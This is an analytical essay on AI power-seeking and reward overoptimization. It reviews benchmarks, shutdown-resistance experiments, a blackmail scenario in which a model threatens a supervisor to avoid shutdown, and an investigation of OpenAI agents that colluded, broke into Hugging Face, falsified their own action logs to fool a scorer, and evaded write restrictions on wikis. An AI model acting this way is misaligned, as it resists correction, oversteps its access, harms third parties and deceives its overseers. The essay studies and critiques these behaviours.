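In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) repeated the setup with newer and larger networks to find out how much extra comparison data helps. Their gold model had 70 billion parameters, and their proxies had 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion. The largest training set contained 300,000 comparisons of answers to 1,000 prompts. They tested the proxies on 128 other prompts, with 8,192 answers per prompt, and recorded the highest gold reward each proxy achieved at any amount of best-of-n sampling.

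That peak grew roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. Going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 multiplies the data by 500 but raises the square root of the logarithm by only 40%. For the smallest proxy, this formula explained 99.2% of the variation in the peaks, compared with 99.0% for a plain logarithm and 57.1% for a straight line. The difference between the two logarithmic formulas was clearer for the larger proxies. The pattern also held when Aouad and colleagues added noise that changed about a third of the labels, though the fit was somewhat looser.

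They also proved a limit in a simplified model where the true rewards of answers follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. The average gain over the original model can be at most

σ × √(2 × min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}),

where K is the KL divergence that the developers allow, M is the number of comparisons and p is the share of all answers that are relevant to a given prompt. If M is 300,000 and p is 0.001, the logarithm is about 6.4, so allowing a divergence above 6.4 cannot raise the limit. Developers who push further take on the risk of overoptimization in exchange for nothing the data can support. But the theorem limits the gain without requiring a fall, since a system that leveled off at the limit would satisfy it too.

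Neither experiment followed a frontier model through its training, and Aouad and colleagues name human preferences and the training of policies as the next things to test. For frontier models in use, there is evidence from incidents. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* describes a May 2026 report by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI systems. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI contributed their most capable internal models, and METR documented 44 incidents in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions, in some cases by fabricating results. This is good evidence that specification gaming persists in the most capable systems, but its rate can't be calculated without knowing how often the agents behaved well. Real performance may well fall as frontier models continue training against a proxy, following the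 curve that Gao and colleagues measured, but these studies don't establish whether it does.

### Power in text games

The theorem that optimal policies tend to seek power is harder to test, because it is about most reward functions and an experiment usually uses only a few. MACHIAVELLI, a benchmark that Pan and colleagues published in 2023, was an early attempt to measure power-seeking in trained agents. An agent plays text-based stories, choosing actions from a menu and earning a reward when it achieves one of the story's goals.

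*Aligning Machiavellian Agents* (2025) describes a test set of 30 games and reports that the benchmark measures power by adding up physical energy, money, influence on other characters' well-being and effects on social status over a playthrough, then averaging across several playthroughs. The main result, as summarized in *AI Deception* (2023), is that agents trained by reinforcement learning without ethical guardrails were the best at achieving their goals and behaved unethically most often. GPT-4 also showed a sharp tradeoff between achieving goals and behaving ethically.

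The benchmark result was useful evidence that training on a reward can teach ruthless behavior when the reward favors it. As a test of the theorem, it has two weaknesses. First, the benchmark counts what the agent did in the story, while Turner and colleagues' POWER measures what an agent could do. An agent that keeps an escape route open and never uses it has more POWER, but it may add nothing to the benchmark's total. Second, the rewards came from stories people had written, and a story about ambition will naturally reward ambitious choices. A closer test would keep each story fixed, reassign the rewards among its endings, and count how often trained agents still gathered power.

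### Asking models about instrumental goals

In 2025, He and colleagues released InstrumentalEval, a benchmark for instrumental convergence in language models. *Steerability of Instrumental-Convergence Tendencies in LLMs* (2026) describes it as 76 handwritten scenarios in six categories, including shutdown evasion, self-replication and deception. In the 2026 study, each tested model writes one response per scenario, and a second model, GPT-5.2, decides whether the response proposes or endorses an instrumental strategy.

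The study mainly tested how easily a short addition to the prompt changes the result. One version encourages instrumental behavior, and another requires openness and acceptance of human overrides. A model's *convergence gap* is the difference between the rates at which it endorses instrumental strategies under the two versions. If a model endorsed them in 60% of scenarios with one addition and 10% with the other (invented figures), its gap would be 50 percentage points, and any single rate would reflect the prompt at least as much as the model.

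Small differences on this benchmark may be due to chance, since with 76 scenarios and one response to each, a measured rate of 10% has a standard error of about 3.4 points. The scenarios were also designed to elicit the behavior, so a rate on them doesn't estimate how often it happens in ordinary use. Hadshar's complaint about the earlier questionnaires, that expressing willingness isn't the same as acting, applies here too, because a response that endorses a plan is only text.

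### The shutdown experiments

In an experiment by Palisade Research, a group that studies dangerous AI behavior, Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues tested whether thirteen models would act to avoid being shut down. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, calls the study the most comprehensive existing assessment of shutdown resistance. Each model got a list of math problems and had to run a command to get the next one. Partway through, a message told the model that running the command again would start a script that shut it down. A model counted as resisting if it still managed to answer later problems.

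Three of the most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, resisted shutdown between 88% and 95% of the time. When the prompt told them to comply with shutdown, the rate fell to 0% for GPT-5 and 2% for o3, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Grok 4's rate was 67% when the prompt made clear that shutdown should go ahead even if it interrupted the task, and 2% when the prompt gave shutdown priority over everything else.

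One objection is that the models were doing what the researchers had asked, since shutdown would interrupt the task in the prompt. Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity*, a July 2025 follow-up by Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda, tested this explanation in an earlier version of Palisade's environment. Rajamanoharan and Nanda read the reasoning that Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote before acting and found a misguided attempt to complete what it took to be the main goal. Once the prompt clearly gave shutdown priority, the resistance disappeared.

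According to Thorstad, the DeepMind team also eliminated resistance in three leading models by telling them how to let the shutdown happen. Resistance also disappeared when the prompt explained that the model would be wiped and replaced by a more capable system. If the models had been trying to survive, being told they would be permanently deleted should have made them resist more.

The follow-up doesn't explain away every number, since it came out before GPT-5 and could not have tested it. Ambiguous instructions don't fully explain the behavior either, because a model given an unclear prompt could choose to allow the shutdown, and these models mostly didn't. People debating the follow-up online found a better description, which separates narrow from general instrumental convergence. In the narrow form, a model resists shutdown because it notices that shutdown would prevent it from finishing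 its task. In the general form, training has given the model a tendency to preserve itself whatever it is doing. One of Palisade's researchers agreed in that discussion that the behavior came largely from something like a drive to complete the task, rather than a wish to survive.

The narrow form is a practical case of the coffee-fetching argument. Because the prompt supplies the goal, the experiment doesn't test the count of reward functions in Turner and colleagues' theorem. It does provide evidence on whether anything in a trained system responds to the incentive, which the theorem leaves open. Something in these three models did respond, though a clear instruction usually outweighed the incentive.

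Thorstad accepts that current systems sometimes resist shutdown but thinks the study provides little evidence about catastrophe, because no model was doing anything harmful when the shutdown came and the study used only one task. He adds that Grok 4 accounted for most of the resistance, and that most of the results for the other twelve models could count as evidence against widespread resistance. The first two points seem right. The third depends on the condition, because without an instruction to comply, all three leading models resisted nearly every time. If greater capability were the cause, an average over thirteen models would hide the trend. But three models are too few to establish such a trend, and they differ in training as well as capability.

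In another experiment, researchers gave Anthropic's Claude 4 fictional emails from which it could learn that a supervisor planned to shut it down at 5 p.m. and was having an affair. The model threatened to reveal the affair unless the supervisor cancelled the shutdown. This shows that a model can connect a threat to its operation with a harmful way of removing that threat. But the researchers had written both the threat and the means of removing it into the story, so the experiment reveals little about how often a model would be in such a position.

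Newer studies have tried to separate self-preservation from other explanations. *Guarded Gradient-Based Activation Steering of Shutdown Responses in Qwen3.5-0.8B* (2026) mentions work by Migliarini and colleagues in which a model decides whether to replace a piece of software, and its role is switched between the program in use and the proposed replacement. A model that judged only the software's merits should give the same answer in both roles. Potter and colleagues studied models that act to preserve a different model. If a model does this when doing so doesn't help with its own task, the power-seeking theorem doesn't explain it, because the theorem concerns an agent's own options.

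In the Qwen study, a very small model chooses between continuing and stopping in invented shutdown scenarios. According to the study, a preference for continuing does not demonstrate a motive to survive. *ShutdownMod* (2026) proposes a way to turn any recorded run of an agent into a shutdown test, which could reduce the dependence on one list of math problems.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was running its agents on ExploitGym, a test of hacking skill. Each agent had to exploit a specified weakness in a program and retrieve a piece of data, the "flag", as proof. Some tasks were unintentionally impossible. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) describe what followed in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Two of the investigators work for METR, and the third, from Redwood Research, was on contract to METR.

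OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents and meant to keep them isolated from one another. About 1,200 of them found a way to communicate, and they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in under a week. Many had impossible tasks and were looking for a way to cheat. About 700 later joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, and they ran their own code on its servers.

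The share of agents that joined the attack depends heavily on which agents are counted. Only a small minority of the agents OpenAI launched were on the message board. But of the 533 that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack began, over 90% quickly joined in. They often acknowledged in their written reasoning that the attack was outside their assignment.

Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents broke into Hugging Face mainly to look for information about how an automated scorer worked. OpenAI had said they did it to steal solutions, and early coverage, including The Decoder's, repeated this explanation. By Wijk and colleagues' account, the agents had worked out how to produce the flag for any task within hours of setting up the board. They didn't think this would be enough, because they believed the scorer would read the record of their actions and disqualify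 anyone who had obtained the flag in the wrong way.

Hundreds of agents attacked a company to defeat a check that OpenAI had never switched on. An agent could have passed by submitting its flag.

The same belief led agents to tamper with the records of their own actions. In the investigators' sample of about 1,300 transcripts, at least 20% of the agents expressed a clear interest in doing so, or around 50% under a looser definition. About 7% of the transcripts contained falsified entries. The falsifications the investigators noticed were all small tests, but larger ones would have been harder to notice. In the cases they saw, the agents' stated purpose was always to fool the automated scorer, never people.

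### How far to trust the account

The investigators spent six days at OpenAI and had too much material to read themselves, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the incident, to analyze it. The Indian Express' *After OpenAI’s bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash* reports that Wijk called this analysis "very credulous" and said the agents' reasoning often swayed it. Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026) quotes the investigators admitting that they might not have detected lies by the model. The conclusions about motives depend on this analysis more than the message totals do.

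The agents gave much attention to altering the record of their actions but almost none to altering their reasoning, apparently because they assumed that the scorer wouldn't look at it. They therefore had little reason to tailor their reasoning to a reader, which makes the conclusions about motives somewhat more believable.

OpenAI also set the scope of the investigation, which concentrated on a single week, although the agents' unauthorized activity had lasted about two months. Shivam reports in *How OpenAI's AI agents found a way to coordinate* that agents had begun leaving notes for one another during training runs in May. OpenAI had reduced the usual safeguards for the July test to measure what the models could do. The investigation did not cover the two questions on which the dispute about trained systems most depends: how the behavior arose in training, and whether the agents would have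 done something worse in other circumstances.

### Which result the attack fits

The attack broadly resembles the proxy model, because the agents pursued a score that gave no weight to Hugging Face's security, and that security suffered. It is also specification gaming in the ordinary sense, because the test was meant to measure skill at exploiting a particular weakness.

The details fit less well. The damage was a side effect of looking for information and did not free resources for the proxy, as it would in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model. The agents also found no general way past the scorer in the week under study, so the harm came with little gain in the proxy. The robot in the model knows its proxy exactly and has no judge to deceive. The agents, however, believed their objective was stricter than the one OpenAI had set and also covered the method, and this belief shifted their effort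 from getting the flag to deceiving the judge.

The agents also gained access, credentials and a means of communication that nobody had given them, because these were useful for what they were trying to do. This is instrumental convergence as Omohundro described it. It also comes close to Carlsmith's definition of power-seeking, which Hadshar used in 2023: active efforts to gain and maintain power in ways the designers didn't intend, arising from problems with the system's objectives. In *METR and Redwood Offer Holy #%^@ Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, thezvi (2026) called the incident "exactly what has been predicted", which is a fair comment on the informal predictions.

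Turner and colleagues' theorem compares the options of one agent across many possible reward functions, but the attack involved many agents with nearly the same objective. Some of the agents also risked their options instead of preserving them, by volunteering for experiments that could ruin their own runs in order to learn something useful to the others.

A utility maximizer could give up its own chance of passing to help others. Coordinators tended to recruit agents with little left to lose, either because their budget was nearly gone or because they thought they had already disqualified themselves. Suppose an agent gives itself a 2% chance of passing, and its experiment has a 10% chance of letting 300 others pass. If it values another agent's success at a thousandth of its own, the experiment is worth 0.1 × 300 × 0.001 = 0.03, which is more than the 0.02 it gives up. This fits Bostrom's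 remark about software that can duplicate itself. But the calculation assumes that the agents cared about one another's success, which doesn't follow from either theorem. Wijk and colleagues report a general inclination to help "peers", which may be a habit from training.

The agents' activity inside Hugging Face dropped sharply on July 12, and Wijk and colleagues attribute this partly to the lack of anything there that would help with tricking the scorer. This suggests that the agents valued the access for one narrow purpose, since an agent that sought power for almost any purpose would presumably have held on to its position. The evidence isn't conclusive, because many of the agents' runs, including those of the attack's main coordinators, ended around the same time for reasons the investigators couldn't determine. Agents also went on to compromise more of OpenAI's own systems after July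 13.

Another group of agents followed a similar pattern without attacking anyone. collusion.wiki's *Discovery of a new OpenAI agent message board* describes about 18,000 posts that agents identifying themselves as OpenAI's left on public wikis, mostly an old German one. The agents apparently had a timed task of looking things up on the internet, and were allowed to read but not write. They found a way to write anyway and shared answers and ways around their restrictions. The researchers call their findings preliminary. They could see only the posts, not the agents' reasoning, so they can describe how the agents cheated but can't tell whether the agents wanted anything beyond a better score.

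## The steps the theorems leave out between power-seeking and catastrophe

The agents that broke into Hugging Face sought access as a means of passing a test. Even if every theorem about power-seeking were true of such systems, a further argument would have to show why one would seek enough power to disempower humanity permanently, and why it would succeed.

### From useful to catastrophic

Thorstad splits the idea of instrumental convergence into three claims, each harder to establish than the one before:

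- **Goal Realization.** Certain things, such as money or survival, would raise the chance that an agent achieves its final goal, for a wide range of goals and situations.
- **Goal Pursuit.** A wide range of intelligent agents would be likely to pursue those things.
- **Catastrophic Goal Pursuit.** They would be likely to pursue them so far that success would permanently and catastrophically disempower humanity.

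In his 2012 definition, Bostrom states Goal Realization and says that it implies Goal Pursuit. Thorstad's example of the bank he would not rob shows how that inference can fail, since an agent with several goals doesn't have to sacrifice the rest for one of them. Catastrophic Goal Pursuit requires a further step. Nearly everyone wants a salary, but few people rob banks and hardly anyone tries to rule the world, partly because most people find the prospect unappealing.

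A small model shows how Goal Realization and Goal Pursuit can hold while Catastrophic Goal Pursuit fails. Let p be the share of the world's resources that an agent takes, from 0 to 1. The agent gains a × p for its own projects and subtracts k × p² for the harm to people. It does best by taking a/(2k), or everything if that exceeds 1. With a = 10 and k = 20, it takes a quarter. More resources would always help its projects, so Goal Realization holds, and it does take some, so Goal Pursuit holds. If a catastrophe requires the agent to take nine-tenths of the resources, Catastrophic Goal Pursuit fails. But the agent takes everything if k falls to 5 while a stays at 10, or if a rises to 40 while k stays at 20.

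Thorstad calls these two kinds of severe misalignment *catastrophic underweighting* and *rapid swamping*. In the first (the low k), the agent gives far too little weight to human disempowerment. In the second (the high a), it values something else so much that an achievable amount outweighs the harm. Most misalignment would be much milder, as in a system that cared slightly too much about people drinking green tea. A proof that more resources help an agent shows only that a is positive, which Clark calls "an incentive, not a prediction".

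Thorstad doubts that language models will be misaligned this badly. Russell imagined a superintelligence that gives everyone tumors because this is the fastest way to test cancer cures. When Thorstad gave GPT-4o the same goal and asked whether it would consider doing this, it refused for the right moral reasons. This is some evidence that a capable system won't read an instruction as crudely as Russell's machine does, but weaker evidence about what a system will do, since many of the agents that joined the July 2026 attack had acknowledged in writing that it was outside their assignment.

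### Where shutdown avoidance enters the argument

Carlsmith's argument for catastrophe has one premise about AI systems seeking power over people, and a later one about this growing into the full disempowerment of humanity. Thorstad thinks Turner and colleagues' best-known conclusion, that optimal policies tend to avoid shutdown, is mostly relevant to the later premise, though it seems to support the earlier one. Shutdown avoidance explains why the obvious response to a system that is already pursuing something that would disempower people, switching it off, could fail. It doesn't explain why the system would start pursuing such a thing.

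A system with a harmless goal might also start by trying to avoid shutdown, then seek control over people because they can shut it down. Thorstad grants that this would support Catastrophic Goal Pursuit if agents saw fully disempowering humanity as necessary to avoid shutdown.

A takeover often wouldn't be necessary. Suppose a system's only goal is to finish a project, and there is a 5% chance that people will interrupt it. A successful takeover would guarantee that the project is finished, and a failed attempt would end it. The attempt is then worthwhile only if it has more than a 95% chance of success. If the system could instead hide a backup copy to cut the risk of interruption to 1%, the attempt would need more than a 99% chance. Any concern for people would raise the threshold further. A system that was almost certain of winning would still make the attempt, which fits Tarsney's view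 that instrumental convergence is most predictive for agents within reach of near-absolute power. For weaker systems, the calculation predicts evasion and concealment, which are still bad, rather than a takeover.

Defenders might instead argue from the theorem's own notion of power. An agent that tends to seek POWER is trying to become better able to achieve its goals, so perhaps it will end up with power over people too. Thorstad replies that an agent can seek POWER in order to save the whales or benefit humanity. To show that the agent would disempower people, defenders have to say what it wants and what would count as achieving it.

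### Evidence from outside the theorems

Defenders have a good answer to much of this, since no single theorem needs to support the whole argument. A result about incentives can be combined with separate evidence about what AI systems can do and how people will use them. *Artificial Intelligence* (Bales, D’Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini, 2024), a review of arguments for catastrophic risk, covers the questions this would involve, which are why AI systems might seek power, why they might get it, why that could lead to catastrophe, and why anyone would build and deploy such systems. The theorems address only the first question.

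The review gives three ways in which AI systems might obtain power. They might be far better than people at tasks such as making money or developing weapons. They might be very numerous, because copying software is cheap, and gain power by cooperating. Or people might hand power over voluntarily, as when a military gives an AI control of its drones. The review also says that people might deploy dangerous systems because companies and governments are competing, because they don't take the danger seriously, or because the systems seem safe until they are in use. According to the review, companies have a business motive to avoid a catastrophe, but that motive is unlikely to help if they can't foresee the misbehavior.

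The Hugging Face attack, which hundreds of agents coordinated, is evidence for the point about numbers. It doesn't show that such a group could keep power against people trying to stop it.

The resource model shows another reason why evidence about capability matters. Suppose two agents both have a = 10. One has k = 500 and wants only 1% of the world's resources. The other has k = 5 and wants everything, but is too weak to take more than 1%. Both take 1%, so an observer can't tell them apart. If both become able to take half, the first still takes 1% and the second takes half. Good behavior by weak systems is therefore weaker evidence about strong ones than it seems, unless researchers can find out why the weak ones behaved well.

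*Take Goodhart Seriously* tries to connect the errors that training leaves in a system, badly specified objectives, Goodhart's law and instrumental convergence in one chain of argument, which it says people have rarely done. It starts by noting that developers often assume, without saying so, that training produces a model that satisfies its objective, and it argues that this assumption fails in practice. If so, the trained system is not quite the perfect optimizer in the proxy model or in Turner and colleagues' theorem, and anyone who combines these results has to allow for the difference.

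Separate evidence can also make a theorem less important. Bales and colleagues report AI researcher Ben Goertzel's point that the danger depends on whether power is useful for the goals future systems actually have, which may not be typical of goals in general. They also note that people might deliberately give a system power-seeking goals, and then nobody would need instrumental convergence to explain the danger. They advise readers to treat the arguments as meant to establish plausibility, not proof or very high probability. That standard is reasonable for a case assembled from parts, but plausibility falls well short of the 80% chance of doom that Hendrycks gave.

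### What Cowen asked for

Cowen's complaints in 2023 amount to a request for a model that can be tested against data and that includes people's tendency to keep the AIs that please them, contracts between people and AIs, and many systems in a decentralized process. The table compares the formal results with these four criteria.

| Result | People keep AIs that please them | Contracts | Many competing systems | Data to test against |
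|---|---|---|---|---|
| Omohundro's drives | No | No | Rivals appear in a few verbal examples | Analogies only |
| Benson-Tilsen and Soares's regions | No | No, though they discuss trade | No | None |
| Turner and colleagues' theorem | No | No | No | None from real systems |
| Turner and Tadepalli's extension | No; training can redirect a system, but the theorem doesn't say toward what | No | No | Illustrations from video games |
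| Krakovna and Kramar's model | Partly; the goal must fit the system's behavior in training | No | No | CoinRun, as an illustration |
| Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's proxy model | No | Partly; the proxy resembles an incomplete contract, but the robot needs no payment | No | Toy simulations, and later experiments with similar curves |

None of the results fully meets any of the requests. Some simple arithmetic suggests that the danger might remain even if the requests were met.

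Selection is one missing step that is easy to add. Suppose 1% of the AIs in use cut corners in a way that pleases users, and each month the number of AIs of each type is multiplied by that type's user rating, which is 1.1 for the corner-cutters and 1.0 for the rest. The corner-cutters are a majority after 49 months. If users notice the damage and lower the corner-cutters' rating to 0.9, their numbers shrink. Selection therefore protects people from the harms they notice in time. In *Does natural selection favor AIs over humans?*, Cowen limited his claim to "the early days" and said it was "perhaps unclear" what pleasing people means over time.

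An employer can get the best possible result from a risk-neutral worker by charging a fixed fee and letting the worker keep everything the work earns. For example, hard work might earn 100 and use up 40 of an AI's resources, while light work earns 50 and uses up 10. With a fee of 45, the AI makes 15 from hard work and loses 5 from light work, so it works hard without supervision. But suppose a shortcut earns an extra 10 and has a 1% chance of causing damage worth 100,000. The expected damage is 1,000, but if the AI has only 500 to lose, its own expected loss is 5, so it takes the shortcut. The contract therefore prevents laziness but doesn't deter the AI from risking disasters too large for it to pay for. It also needs someone able to enforce it against the AI.

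Cowen's criticism is strongest where he says the main question is whether the whole system will be "tolerably decentralized and cooperative". The theorems are about one agent. In a world of many, systems from different developers might restrain one another, or they might cooperate against the people in charge. The agents on the message board mostly helped each other, but they all came from one company and had nearly the same task, so their behavior is weak evidence of how rival systems would behave.

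People in a later forum discussion disagreed about what a fair standard for data would be. One participant thought that technical questions called for technical models, and political ones for expert judgment and wargames. Good models of fission exist, but nobody expects a mathematical model of whether Iran's leaders will decide to build nuclear weapons. Someone replied that economists don't count surveys of experts as models, and that Cowen would want to see the incentives of the AI companies, the AIs, and perhaps regulators and thieves. Both points seem right. The first explains why a complete mathematical model is too much to ask for, but it doesn't excuse the lack of an economic model of how AI companies compete, which economists know how to build.

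### What an informative model would need

Cowen assumed that someone could build a good model by trying. In *Extinction Risks from AI* (2024), Kovarik, van Merwijk and Mattsson question this assumption. They define *Extinction-level Goodhart's Law* as the hypothesis that virtually any goal specification, "pursued to the extreme", will result in human extinction. They ask what a model would have to contain for anyone to learn much from it about an argument for this hypothesis, without saying whether the hypothesis is true.

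This is the weak version of the law, because it describes only what happens as optimization increases without limit. *Formalising Catastrophic Goodhart*, a related series of posts, points out that someone can accept it and still doubt that AI is dangerous, because real systems might never optimize that hard. A quantitative version would have to specify how much optimization is dangerous. *Weak vs Quantitative Extinction-level Goodhart's Law* notes that this could mean either that every badly specified goal has some dangerous level of optimization, or that a single level is dangerous for all of them. If goal number n becomes dangerous at level 10ⁿ, for instance, every goal is dangerous at some level, but a system limited to level 1,000 is dangerous with only the first three.

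To explain their method, Kovarik and colleagues imagine Alice, who points a rocket straight at the Moon, and Bob, who argues that it will miss because the Moon will have moved. A model with a stationary Moon can't settle their disagreement, even if it is accurate in every other way. The paper then breaks an argument for the extinction law into steps and derives one condition from each.

| Step in the argument | What the model needs | Example that fails |
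|---|---|---|
| People can't specify their values perfectly | Concepts such as "human" and "harm" must not be basic elements of the model | A game with two actions labeled "help" and "harm" |
| An imperfect goal gives the AI a reason to disrupt its surroundings | The AI can modify or dismantle almost anything | A virtual conference venue full of inert objects |
| Extreme disruption kills everyone | Some outcomes represent human extinction | A racing game in which a boat can crash |
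| A powerful AI gets around restrictions | At least one way of doing so | A model of Earth built inside the computer game Minecraft |

A model can meet the last condition in four ways: it can include other agents or powerful processes that react to the AI, let the AI copy itself, treat every restriction as a physical part of the world that the AI can attack, or contain possibilities its designer didn't know about. The paper gives the example of a robot told to stay inside a chalk circle. The robot could persuade someone to act for it, upload its code to a nearby computer, rub out the chalk, or find an unforeseen way to manipulate its overseer.

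The model's designers must also have tried to make it reasonably accurate, since anyone can invent a world in which AI kills people. For the analysis to be rigorous, an outstanding team of experts should be able to find a strategy for each goal and prove that it is nearly optimal.

The formal results on power-seeking and proxies do well on solvability but poorly on most other criteria. In the five-state example of Turner and colleagues' theorem, no state has parts to dismantle or represents people dying. The proxy model treats each thing people care about as a basic quantity, which removes the difficulty of saying what people care about. In Benson-Tilsen and Soares's Bit Universe, an agent can burn nearly every cell in a region, which a reader could interpret as extinction, but the agent is outside the universe and nothing inside reacts to it.

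Kovarik and colleagues argue that each condition makes a model more complicated, so a model that met them all might be too complicated to analyze. The real world meets every condition except solvability. Experiments are not an easy alternative, because realistic ones might require building the dangerous system. If the danger exists, it could therefore be "invisible to existing scientific methods."

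The conclusion is plausible, but the paper shows only that simple models leave things out, not that every adequate model is beyond analysis. The solvability requirement also seems too strict. In the board game Hex, mathematicians can prove that the first player has a winning strategy on a board of any size, although nobody knows what it is for large boards. Turner and colleagues' theorem also covers environments whose optimal policies nobody could calculate. A proof about a complicated world requires only that the world have the right general property, although showing that the real world has it may be just as hard.

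Kovarik and colleagues also leave open the possibility of dividing the question into independent parts and studying each with a manageable model. The theorems could contribute in this way, but only if the parts are independent, and some probably aren't. For example, how strongly people resist an AI affects both whether it seeks power and whether it succeeds.

A commenter on the forum version of *Extinction Risks from AI* objected to using literal extinction as the outcome, because whether extinction happens depends on things that are very hard to reason about, such as whether aliens would pay an AI to preserve human minds. Kovarik replied that the argument about models doesn't depend on the exact outcome. That seems right, since a model of permanent loss of control would have to meet nearly all the same conditions.

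### If nobody can build a good model

Two 2023 replies to Cowen anticipated this problem and drew nearly opposite lessons from it. The LessWrong commenter who wrote about ground sloths thought a real threat can exist long before anyone could model it or test the model against data. A commenter on *Tyler Cowen’s challenge to develop an ‘actual mathematical model’ for AI X-Risk* thought that "mathematization of (almost) nothing is even worse than nothing", and that researchers should explore the technology and learn to watch for risks.

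The sloth example is persuasive partly because everyone knows how it turned out. It also understates what an observer could have modeled. Suppose there are a million sloths, their numbers can grow by at most 5% a year, and a new predator kills 80,000 a year. The sloths would be gone in about twenty years. Anyone could have done this calculation before the predator existed, but nobody could have calculated whether the descendants of chimpanzees would become that predator. Similarly, the theorems about AI describe what follows if a certain kind of agent appears.

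Mathematics can be useful without producing a forecast, though the other commenter is right that a precise-looking number can hide how little anyone knows. Working through the cases in the proxy model shows that the damage depends on how low the machine can push what the proxy omits, which is easy to miss in a story about King Midas. *Systems dynamics model for pausing AI* defends a similar use of models. It says that combining many uncertain claims makes the result "somewhat arbitrary", and it treats an implausible result as a reason to reconsider the beliefs that produced it. This helps find contradictions, but a modeler who rejects every surprising result will also reject any that are correct.

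The lack of a convincing model is more reassuring the more likely a real danger was to have produced one by now. Suppose a reader starts with a 10% probability that the danger is real, and that a convincing model could appear only if it is. If a real danger had a 50% chance of producing such a model by now, its absence lowers the reader's estimate to about 5.3%. If the chance was only 5%, the estimate falls to about 9.5%. Kovarik and colleagues' argument is a reason to favor the 5% assumption. So is the lack of effort, since one person who replied to Cowen said they would love to fund a well-regarded economist to build such models if there were money for it.

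Skeptics therefore can't treat Cowen's unanswered request as strong evidence of safety. They sometimes argue from history instead. *Red teaming existential risk from AI* says that forecasts should start from human extinction's base rate of zero, though it concedes that the past is a limited guide. That limit is more serious than it may seem, because no human historian could ever have recorded a different rate. The essay argues more persuasively that forecasts more than about five years ahead are too hard to check to be of much use to governments deciding whether to halt progress.

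If the danger can't be modeled, people who believe in it can't claim that a model supports a figure such as 80%, and Cowen's question to Hendrycks about how well validated a model should be before someone announces such a figure is hard for them to answer. They also can't count the difficulty of modeling the danger as evidence for it, because an imaginary danger would be just as hard to model. Their case has to rest on evidence about particular steps, such as how training on long tasks affects a system's goals, and on the argument that even a small chance of permanently losing control is worth spending money to reduce. That argument doesn't require an exact probability, but it does require some reason to think that the chance isn't negligible and that the spending would reduce it.
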